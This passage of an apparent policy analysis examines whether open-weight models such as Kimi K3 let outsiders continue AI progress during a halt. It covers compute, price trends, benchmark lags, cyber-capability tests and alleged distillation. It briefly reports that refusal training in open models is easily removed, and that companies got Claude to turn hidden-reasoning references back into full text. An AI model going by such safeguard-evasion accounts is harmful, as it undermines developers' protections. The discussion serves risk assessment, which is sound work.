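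Downloading a model also lets its holder avoid monitoring, because someone who runs K3 on private machines has no account with Moonshot, and no log of the questions reaches anyone else. NTIA adds that others may have trouble noticing changes to a model unless the person who made them uploads the result. Researchers are working on ways to trace where a model came from, for example by hiding an identifying mark in its weights. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics and describes them as likely to be useful, although people can get around them with some effort.

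Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove those refusals. UK AISI finds that current safeguards against such tampering in open models are easy to undo. A planner should therefore assume that a determined holder can use all of an open model's abilities, including those its developer tried to block.

The license still gives Moonshot some power over companies it can identify and locate. For example, Moonshot can sue a cloud platform that resells K3 without an agreement. The license is little help against an anonymous user or a foreign government whose courts would not enforce it.

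### Possession and capacity

Moonshot had K3's weights before anyone else but could not serve everyone who wanted to use it. On July 19, three days after the launch, it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. Requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its projections, and it reserved its available compute for existing subscribers (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). It promised to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity.

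*Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) links the pause to China's wider difficulty in getting AI chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that American export controls have limited Chinese developers' compute, and that the developers talk about this all the time. The pause fits that account, but it is weak evidence of how much the controls matter, since a popular launch can also overwhelm a company that faces no controls.

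Releasing K3's weights eased Moonshot's shortage of chips. Chan argues that a developer who releases a model's weights gains the use of compute that other companies have already paid for. Willison found that on the day of K3's release, seven outside companies were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Moonshot earns less from a customer who uses another host, although large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot and may have to pay it, but K3 reaches people whom Moonshot lacked the chips to serve.

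A Chinese developer can have its model run on chips that export controls bar it from buying, if someone elsewhere owns them and is willing to host it. Compute concentration then matters in a different way, because those chips are often in countries that might join a halt, and the companies that run them are easy to find. A jurisdiction that joined could order its own hosts to drop a model. Outsiders would keep the weights but lose most of the borrowed capacity.

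A large outsider with only its own chips can still run many copies of a downloaded model. At 32 H100s per copy, Huawei's data center at Horinger could run about 3,000 copies of K3 if it did nothing else, and each copy can answer many users at once. A person with one ordinary computer can have the same weights but can't run K3 at a useful speed.

### How fast the price of a given score falls

The number of chips needed to do a given piece of work is also falling. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured this through prices in *The Price of Progress*. They took token prices from copies of Artificial Analysis's website that the Internet Archive saved between April 2024 and October 2025, and kept the cheapest provider for each model. Epoch AI's records gave them each model's benchmark score and the number of tokens it used. They multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of running the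 whole benchmark, which includes the long chains of reasoning that a price per token doesn't reflect. For GPQA-Diamond, they had 138 prices covering 93 models.

They then fitted the equation

ln *P* = *a* + *b* · logit(*S*) + *c* · *t*,

where *P* is the cost of running the benchmark, *S* is the score and *t* is the date in years. The logit, ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further points are harder to win. The coefficient *c* is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−*c*) each year.

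Gundlach and colleagues' main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA-Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems. When they included all models, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. They had only 21 prices for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and that result is so uncertain that it is consistent with no progress.

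Falling prices can reflect cheaper chips, thinner profit margins or better methods. One estimate isolates the effect of better methods by using only open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so competition should push their price down toward the cost of the chips. Dividing the fall in their price by the fall in hardware prices leaves a gain of about 3× a year, attributed to better methods.

That step depends on effective competition among hosts. K3 gives some reason to doubt that competition, because most outside hosts on OpenRouter opened at exactly Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. They may have similar costs, or they may be copying Moonshot's prices. The paper's data end well before K3 and its license, so this does not undermine the 3× figure for the earlier models. But hosts of K3 may be slower to cut prices.

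Prices fell fastest for the best models, by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7 in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the stronger models more. Inefficient first models, which inflated Scher's estimates, may also explain some of the difference.

For an outsider with a fixed stock of chips, the relevant rate is 3× a year, because the rest of the fall comes mostly from chips it can't buy and margins it doesn't pay. At that rate, the same chips could do a hundred times as much work at a given level of capability after a little over four years. This would usually take new models, so somebody has to keep training and releasing them. Better software for the same weights also helps. For example, an independent programmer sped up K3's attention code on H100s, and vLLM adopted the changes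 within about a day.

### What one graphics card can run

Renting hardware at $64 an hour would not deter a company, and someone who already owns a gaming computer can run a model on it at no extra cost. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware in 6 to 12 months. That is the time from when a closed model reaches a benchmark score to the release of an open model that matches it and runs on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

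In Epoch AI's data, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of the time when it came out in December 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which fits on one graphics card, scored 53 in July 2025, about eight months later. In Epoch AI's figures from LMArena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, o1 was still slightly ahead, 1,398 to 1,382.

Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate also comes from a period when teaching small models to reason produced many of the gains, and developers can't repeat that step.

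More recent evidence is thin and mixed. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a talk by a developer of software for running AI locally, forecasts that a model running on a 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models of mid-2026, in roughly 18 months. That is slower than Epoch AI's estimate, even though GLM-5.2 already trailed the best closed models. But the 27-billion-weight Qwen model that Willison wrote about in August 2026 came within a point of a DeepSeek model about sixty times its size.

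K3's weights need nearly fifty times the memory of that card. Within a year or two, a different and much smaller model with K3's abilities may run on gaming computers. Once such a model exists, chip controls can hardly limit who runs it, because people already own the cards it needs.

### Whether running costs matter

When Scher and Shah argued over reasoning models, Scher thought the cost of running a model was too small to stop anyone intent on mass harm, while Shah thought it mattered for the hardest tasks.

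For a single harmful act, the evidence favors Scher. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 per release. A criminal group could easily afford that, and so could many individuals. Advice costs even less, since a million tokens of K3 output, the length of several long books, costs $15.

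Suppose a large project runs a thousand AI agents doing research around the clock, each writing 50 tokens a second. One agent writes 4.3 million tokens a day, which costs $65 at K3's price, so a thousand cost about $24 million a year, not counting the text they read. Renting enough chips for the training run estimated above, 3,000 H100s for three months, would cost about $13 million at Hyperstack's rate of $2 per GPU-hour. On these assumptions, a year of using the model at this scale costs more than the final training run did. The agents would also need more chips for their experiments.

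Falling prices only partly weaken this constraint. If the price of a given benchmark score keeps falling 5× to 10× a year, then in one year the same thousand agents would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose during their study, because people moved on to larger models that reason for longer. A research project competing with others will probably move to such models too.

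Running costs therefore offer almost no protection against misuse by small groups, which depends mainly on whether the weights are released. They offer more protection against an outsider who wants to use a downloaded model as a research workforce, and a shortage of chips also limits how many agents and experiments that outsider can run. The $24 million is a serious obstacle for a university laboratory or a small company, but a minor expense for a government or a large technology firm, which would have more difficulty getting the chips.

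## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The closer open-weight models are to the frontier, the more capability outsiders gain by downloading them. Estimates of the gap range from about two months to about ten. Researchers measure the gap differently, and open-weight models do better on some kinds of tests than on others.

### What the lag measures

The open-closed lag on a test is the time from the date any closed model first scored at least as high as a given open model to the date that open model came out.

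For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). But the best closed model, Anthropic's week-old Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points higher. The lag would still have been 3.4 months if Fable 5 had scored 55 or 90, because it depends only on when open and closed models reached GLM-5.2's score. The lag is the better measure for dangers that require only a fixed level of capability, and the gap in points is better for dangers that depend on outmatching an opponent.

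The lag is also not the time open models will need to reach the present frontier. In June, nobody could know when an open model would match Fable 5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgraded K3, had passed Fable 5 by November 4. Fable 5's lead over open models therefore lasted at most 148 days, or 4.9 months. The lead may have been longer than GLM-5.2's 3.4-month lag in June, but the two figures come from different indexes.

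The lag also grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On December 3 it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Moonshot had announced the model on October 23 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and the lag up to that date was 52 days. A halt could begin on any day, so the average lag over all days is a better guide for planners than the lag on release days.

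Most measurements of the lag count from a closed model's release, but companies finish training models well before they release them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. By Raschka's count, Amazon's open model Ergo matched Fable 5 175 days after that release. Counting from mid-February instead would make the lag 289 days. This correction is probably too large, because open developers also take time to release a finished model.

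### Averages on public benchmarks

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed closed ones by three months on average since January 2023, and by about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated a gap of four months and eight points for January 1 to May 28 of that year, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the open model with the highest score so far. It then finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resamples the benchmark results many times and recomputes the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule favors open models. If an open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would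 be six months.

The lag is also sensitive to small differences in score, because the frontier moves in steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would only have tied the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025, and its lag would have been more than eight months. The margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the data are consistent with a lag of either five months or eight.

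An unchanged model's score can also shift over time. In the October 2025 data, OpenAI's o3 scored 144, almost six points below GPT-5. By May 2026 it scored 147, less than three points below. The model had not changed, so the shift presumably came from new benchmark results and a new fit. An open model level with o3 would have halved its measured gap with GPT-5 without any improvement.

Raschka uses a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, because the tests in the better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version. He counts from the first publicly available closed model that reached the score to the day the open weights came out:

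| Open model | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

These lags range from about two months to about six. They are measured on the day of release, when a model's lag is shortest, so they should be shorter than Epoch AI's daily averages. On December 3, the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, and the best Chinese one was 93 days behind. At the time, K3.1 Pro scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model.

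Even for a single model, the measured lag depends on the index. Cloutier and colleagues tested K3 on benchmarks of agent work, such as programming in a terminal and searching the web, and it scored higher than Fable 5. By that measure, K3's weights came out at most 48 days behind the frontier, about half of Raschka's 95. They still prefer Fable 5 for their own daily work, because they think benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for it and that Anthropic has built better products around its model.

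DeepSeek-R1 gives the opposite result. Raschka counts 130 days from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to R1 in January 2025. But on the reasoning benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 did not close the gap with o1-preview. DeepSeek's updated version of R1 closed it in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

The indexes also rank closed models differently. Franzen reported that K3.1 Pro had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. That same week, GPT-6 Astra was tied for first on Epoch AI's index.

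### Public tests and private ones

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so developers can train on them or on close imitations. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-model developers tune more aggressively for public ones. If so, averages based mostly on public benchmarks understate how far open models trail.

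*How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the private machine-learning programming test WeirdML, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It sets score thresholds, five percentage points apart on most benchmarks, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. Across about 110 such gaps, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

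The method probably makes both figures somewhat too high. When a new open model scores much higher than earlier ones, it crosses several thresholds at once, including some that closed models crossed long before. The team counts all these gaps, while the lag as defined above uses only the highest score. Kimi K2.5, for example, has a ten-month gap on one threshold, although the team says the model itself was less than ten months behind. This bias affects both groups of benchmarks, so it does not explain why the private figure is almost twice the public one.

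Other flaws in the data bear more heavily on private tests:

- People who run private tests often use outside hosts for Chinese models, to keep the questions away from the developer. A badly configured host can make a model perform worse.
- OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and has access to most of its problems.
- The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, sends its questions to the companies' own services when it tests closed models, so some may have leaked.

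All three make the private gap look larger than it is. However, the team suspects that developers of open models also train on the kinds of tasks that private benchmarks use, because tasks with checkable answers suit both training and testing. If so, the gap might be even larger on ordinary work, which is harder to score.

Few benchmarks have scores for all the important models, so the team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which measured gaps to keep, then overruled some of its rejections. Some scores, especially from 2023 and 2024, come from the models' developers.

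CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provides better evidence because it runs open models on its own servers and commits to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It puts all models on a single scale, much as Ho and colleagues did, and finds when American models reached the open model's level. In April 2026 CAISI tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro this way and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as closed models from two months earlier.

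CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science test GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty setup is an unlikely cause of the difference. V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek's report didn't include. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 46%, against 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished PortBench, which asks models to rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% against 78%.

The eight-month lag amounted to a large gap in capability. GPT-5.5, which came out a day before V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about one time in fifteen.

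In July 2026 CAISI published a similar test, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would have made the lag two months or less.

CAISI's results on programming show how much the choice of test matters:

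| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, and by 36 on PortBench, whose questions are unpublished. Differences in points shrink as scores approach 100%, but the gap is still larger on PortBench when scores are converted to odds. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench. Opus 4.8's odds, however, are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. Training on public questions may therefore explain only part of the pattern, and some closed models may be unusually good at the long programming tasks in PortBench.

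Other tests in CAISI's set no longer distinguish between models. On three mathematics contests, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on two of them. An index that gives such tests much weight will show a short lag regardless of how far open-weight models trail on harder tasks.

CAISI's estimates compare Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones. This matters little for now, since the strongest open models are Chinese. The WeirdML team repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models and got basically the same results back to July 2024. Before that, Meta led in open models, and Chinese open models lagged by notably longer.

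### Hacking ability

Governments have measured the lag most carefully for hacking, where closed models improved sharply in 2026. The British AI Security Institute gave its first public estimate that July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It put open models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was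 five months older.

The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new.

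AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The cause of a failure is also unclear. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. The simulations have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds in them might still fail against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly.

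Open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the average costs were:

| Pair | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

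AISI used other hosts for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed. The cost advantage also depends on which models are compared. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

In CAISI's own hacking tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a lag of a little over four months, which is consistent with the shorter British figure. GLM-5.2 was again far behind the frontier. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

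GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, were among the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its lag estimate did not predict whether open models would match them as quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests in July, suggests that three months had not been enough for open models to catch up. In these tests, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

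The gap was widest at the most dangerous step, running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. K3 did this in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable closed models did it in 20 on average. The test was preliminary and used one exploit benchmark and one simulated network, and the agencies did not express the gap as a lag in months.

K3's weakness at hacking contrasts sharply with its strong results on general indexes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If K3 learned partly from the answers of closed models, few of those answers would include working attacks, because the models' developers try to block requests for them. But nobody has shown that this is the cause, and Moonshot may have put less work into hacking skills.

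Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. The Anthropic paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete attacks by itself, an ability the paper traces to Mythos Preview five months earlier. It adds that CAISI's September 17 assessment found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open model for hacking. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and stands to benefit from warnings about open models, but GLM-5.3 also built working attacks in Epoch AI's test on Firefox. Because GLM-5.3 may share this ability without matching Mythos Preview's score, five months is probably a lower bound on its lag.

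Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the score the closed frontier had six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's newsletter of October 23 counts those months back from its own date, but Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 as an open model on August 21. If the newsletter's count is right, the lag at release was two months shorter, at four to five months. That is close to AISI's result for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks, so the two estimates may differ mainly in the date to which they measure the lag.

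### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

The table sets out the measurements with the trend each one shows.

| Source | What it covers | Lag in months | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Daily average on a mostly public index, early 2026 | 4, or 6 with strict matching | Slightly longer than the 3 months measured for 2023–2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 public, 8–10 private | Growing since January 2025 |
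| Raschka | Selected releases, 2024–2026 | 2–6 | No clear direction |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | Single measurement |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 on hacking | Single measurement |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 | Down from 6–10 |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Single measurement |

Every source finds that open models trail closed ones by less than a year. For general capability, CAISI's six to eight months seems the best estimate, because its method controls for more of the known problems than the others. It is consistent with Epoch AI's strict figure and lies between the WeirdML team's public and private results. For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate. Counting from the end of training instead of release might add some months to either estimate.

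The trend is less certain, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. The WeirdML team found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Comparisons that start earlier tend to show the gap narrowing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, used external data to report that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

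Cloutier and colleagues explain the swings by dividing the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agent eras. At the start of each era, one company finds a new way to improve models and pulls ahead, then others work out the method and catch up. They argue that each catch-up has taken half as long as the one before. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the first model of the agent era.

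The halving is based on only three eras and depends on the study's choice of benchmarks and starting models. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the study's tests, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2's score. The measurement also stops once an open model catches the first model of an era, by which time better closed models are usually available. The halving fits well with AISI's finding that the lag on hacking has shortened, but neither result shows that open models are getting closer to the best closed model of the day.

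CAISI found a lag of eight months for V4 Pro in April and six months for GLM-5.2 in June. The two-month difference is too small to read as a trend, because the models came from different developers and the benchmarks changed between assessments. ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro did badly, does not appear in the assessment of GLM-5.2.

The capability gap may be growing even if the lag in months is not. On Epoch AI's index, the best closed score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, about 1.1 points a month. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a pace of about 2.2 points a month, double the earlier one. Changes to the scale may account for some of this, as they did for o3. A six-month lag equaled about seven points at the earlier pace and equals about thirteen at the later one.

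## Whether outsiders could continue once the leaders stop

Premise 5 of the erosion argument concerns what outsiders could do after the leaders stop supplying new ideas and models. No measurement of the lag tests this directly, because all of them come from years when the leaders kept advancing and the followers kept learning from them.

### Reading a lag as a delay

Scher and colleagues estimate that other developers would catch up with the leaders around six months into an American pause, or a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese halt. They cite only Artificial Analysis's benchmark index for these estimates. They seem to have assumed that a developer a given number of months behind the leaders would need the same number of months to catch up once the leaders stopped.

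That works if the follower keeps its speed after the halt. Suppose it trails by *λ* months, and a share *s* of its progress depends on things that end when the leaders stop. It then reaches the halted level after

*T* = *λ* / (1 − *s*).

With a six-month lag, the delay is six months if *s* is zero, a year if *s* is one half, and two and a half years if *s* is four fifths.

For an outsider trying to match the leaders, *s* should be fairly small, because the leaders have already done the work it is trying to match. Their methods would keep leaking out, and outsiders could keep training on the answers of the leaders' last models as long as customers could still use those models, which the draft treaty would allow. That is why the delay in Gan's model can be only twelve months, rather than the 32 the formula would give, even though 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader.

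An outsider trying to pass the leaders has nothing to absorb from beyond the level where they stopped, and *s* counts in full. But a halt could also speed followers up, since researchers, customers and investors might leave the halted companies for those still working.

The couple-of-years figure is the weaker of the two. It reflects how far behind developers outside the United States and China are in the models they have trained themselves, but they could also use models trained by others. After a joint halt, they would still have every open-weight model released before it. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, so they would start close to the level where the leaders stopped without training anything. Getting further might take them much longer than two years, because no stronger developer would be left to learn from.

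### What followers draw from leaders

| What followers get | What happens to it after a halt |
|---|---|
| Proof that a result is possible | Remains, up to the halted level |
| Published or leaked methods | Old ones remain, few new ones appear |
| Model outputs to train on | Remain available while the leaders' models stay in service |
| Released weights | Copies remain, new releases stop |
| Staff | May become easier to hire |
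| Chips, bought, rented or smuggled | Halting governments can restrict them |

Knowing that a capability is achievable can itself help a developer a lot, because it shows that the effort can succeed. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 is ten times that.

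Methods and people move in both directions between the leaders and outsiders. DeepSeek developed a memory-saving form of attention and a widely used reinforcement learning method, and the leaders read published papers too. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French company with much less compute, but the leaders also recruit from smaller rivals and pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, though a halt could remove that pay advantage.

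### What companies and officials have documented about distillation

The fiercest dispute is over training on other models' outputs. Strictly, distillation means training a small model to match the probabilities a larger one assigns to each possible next token. The companies and officials involved use the word more loosely to mean training on text generated by a stronger model, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls synthetic data.

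As early as 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and was using new methods to hide it. Less than two weeks later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese companies in a second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

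| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

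The columns cover different periods, so they don't give a growth rate. MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with American models. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

Claude's written-out reasoning was the main target, because a student model can learn from it how to reach an answer. Anthropic hides the full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Anthropic also found that both companies had quietly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training.

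On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six companies. It described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement" (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). The advisory also alleges that DeepSeek trained R1 on distilled data and that the company's claim to have used very little compute was therefore false (Caixin Global, *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026). On September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

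The accused companies have said little. None of the first three had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop in July. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba, which Anthropic first accused in June, did not answer even the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's commerce ministry did reply to the advisory, calling the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

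Anthropic says it traced accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic sells competing models and supports export controls, and outsiders cannot check its logs. Still, the allegations are specific, OpenAI and three agencies make similar ones, and the ministry, in its reply, defends the practice more than it denies it. The claim that Chinese companies trained on American models' outputs at scale seems well supported.

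The advisory's charge that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 in training K3 is shakier. Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Moonshot introduced K3, so the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. Anthropic's September report mentions Fable in only one distillation case, an attempt by Zhipu. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to the lack of public evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

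### How much of the lag distillation explains

Nobody seems to have measured how much distillation contributes to outsiders' progress. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on distillation, but gave no figure. The agencies inferred its importance from the scale of the campaigns, but the number of exchanges shows only how much data a company collected, not how much its model improved. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues) proposes a way to estimate the degree of distillation in a model, but not how many months distillation saves.

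Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. The saving depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA-Diamond and several orders of magnitude on a set of mathematics problems. The distilled model also has to be fairly large. On AIME, a mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, while the distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

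The lag gives a rough check on how much followers gain from shortcuts. On the earlier assumptions (threefold yearly progress in algorithms and fivefold growth in compute), developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be ten months behind. Chinese developers are usually said to be six months behind, which corresponds to a compute gap of only 3.9×. All their shortcuts together, of which distillation is only one, would then be worth about 2.6× in compute, or four months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead, the expected lag is seven months and the shortcuts are worth only one month. That one-month estimate is probably too low, because the tenfold rate already includes some gains from distillation.

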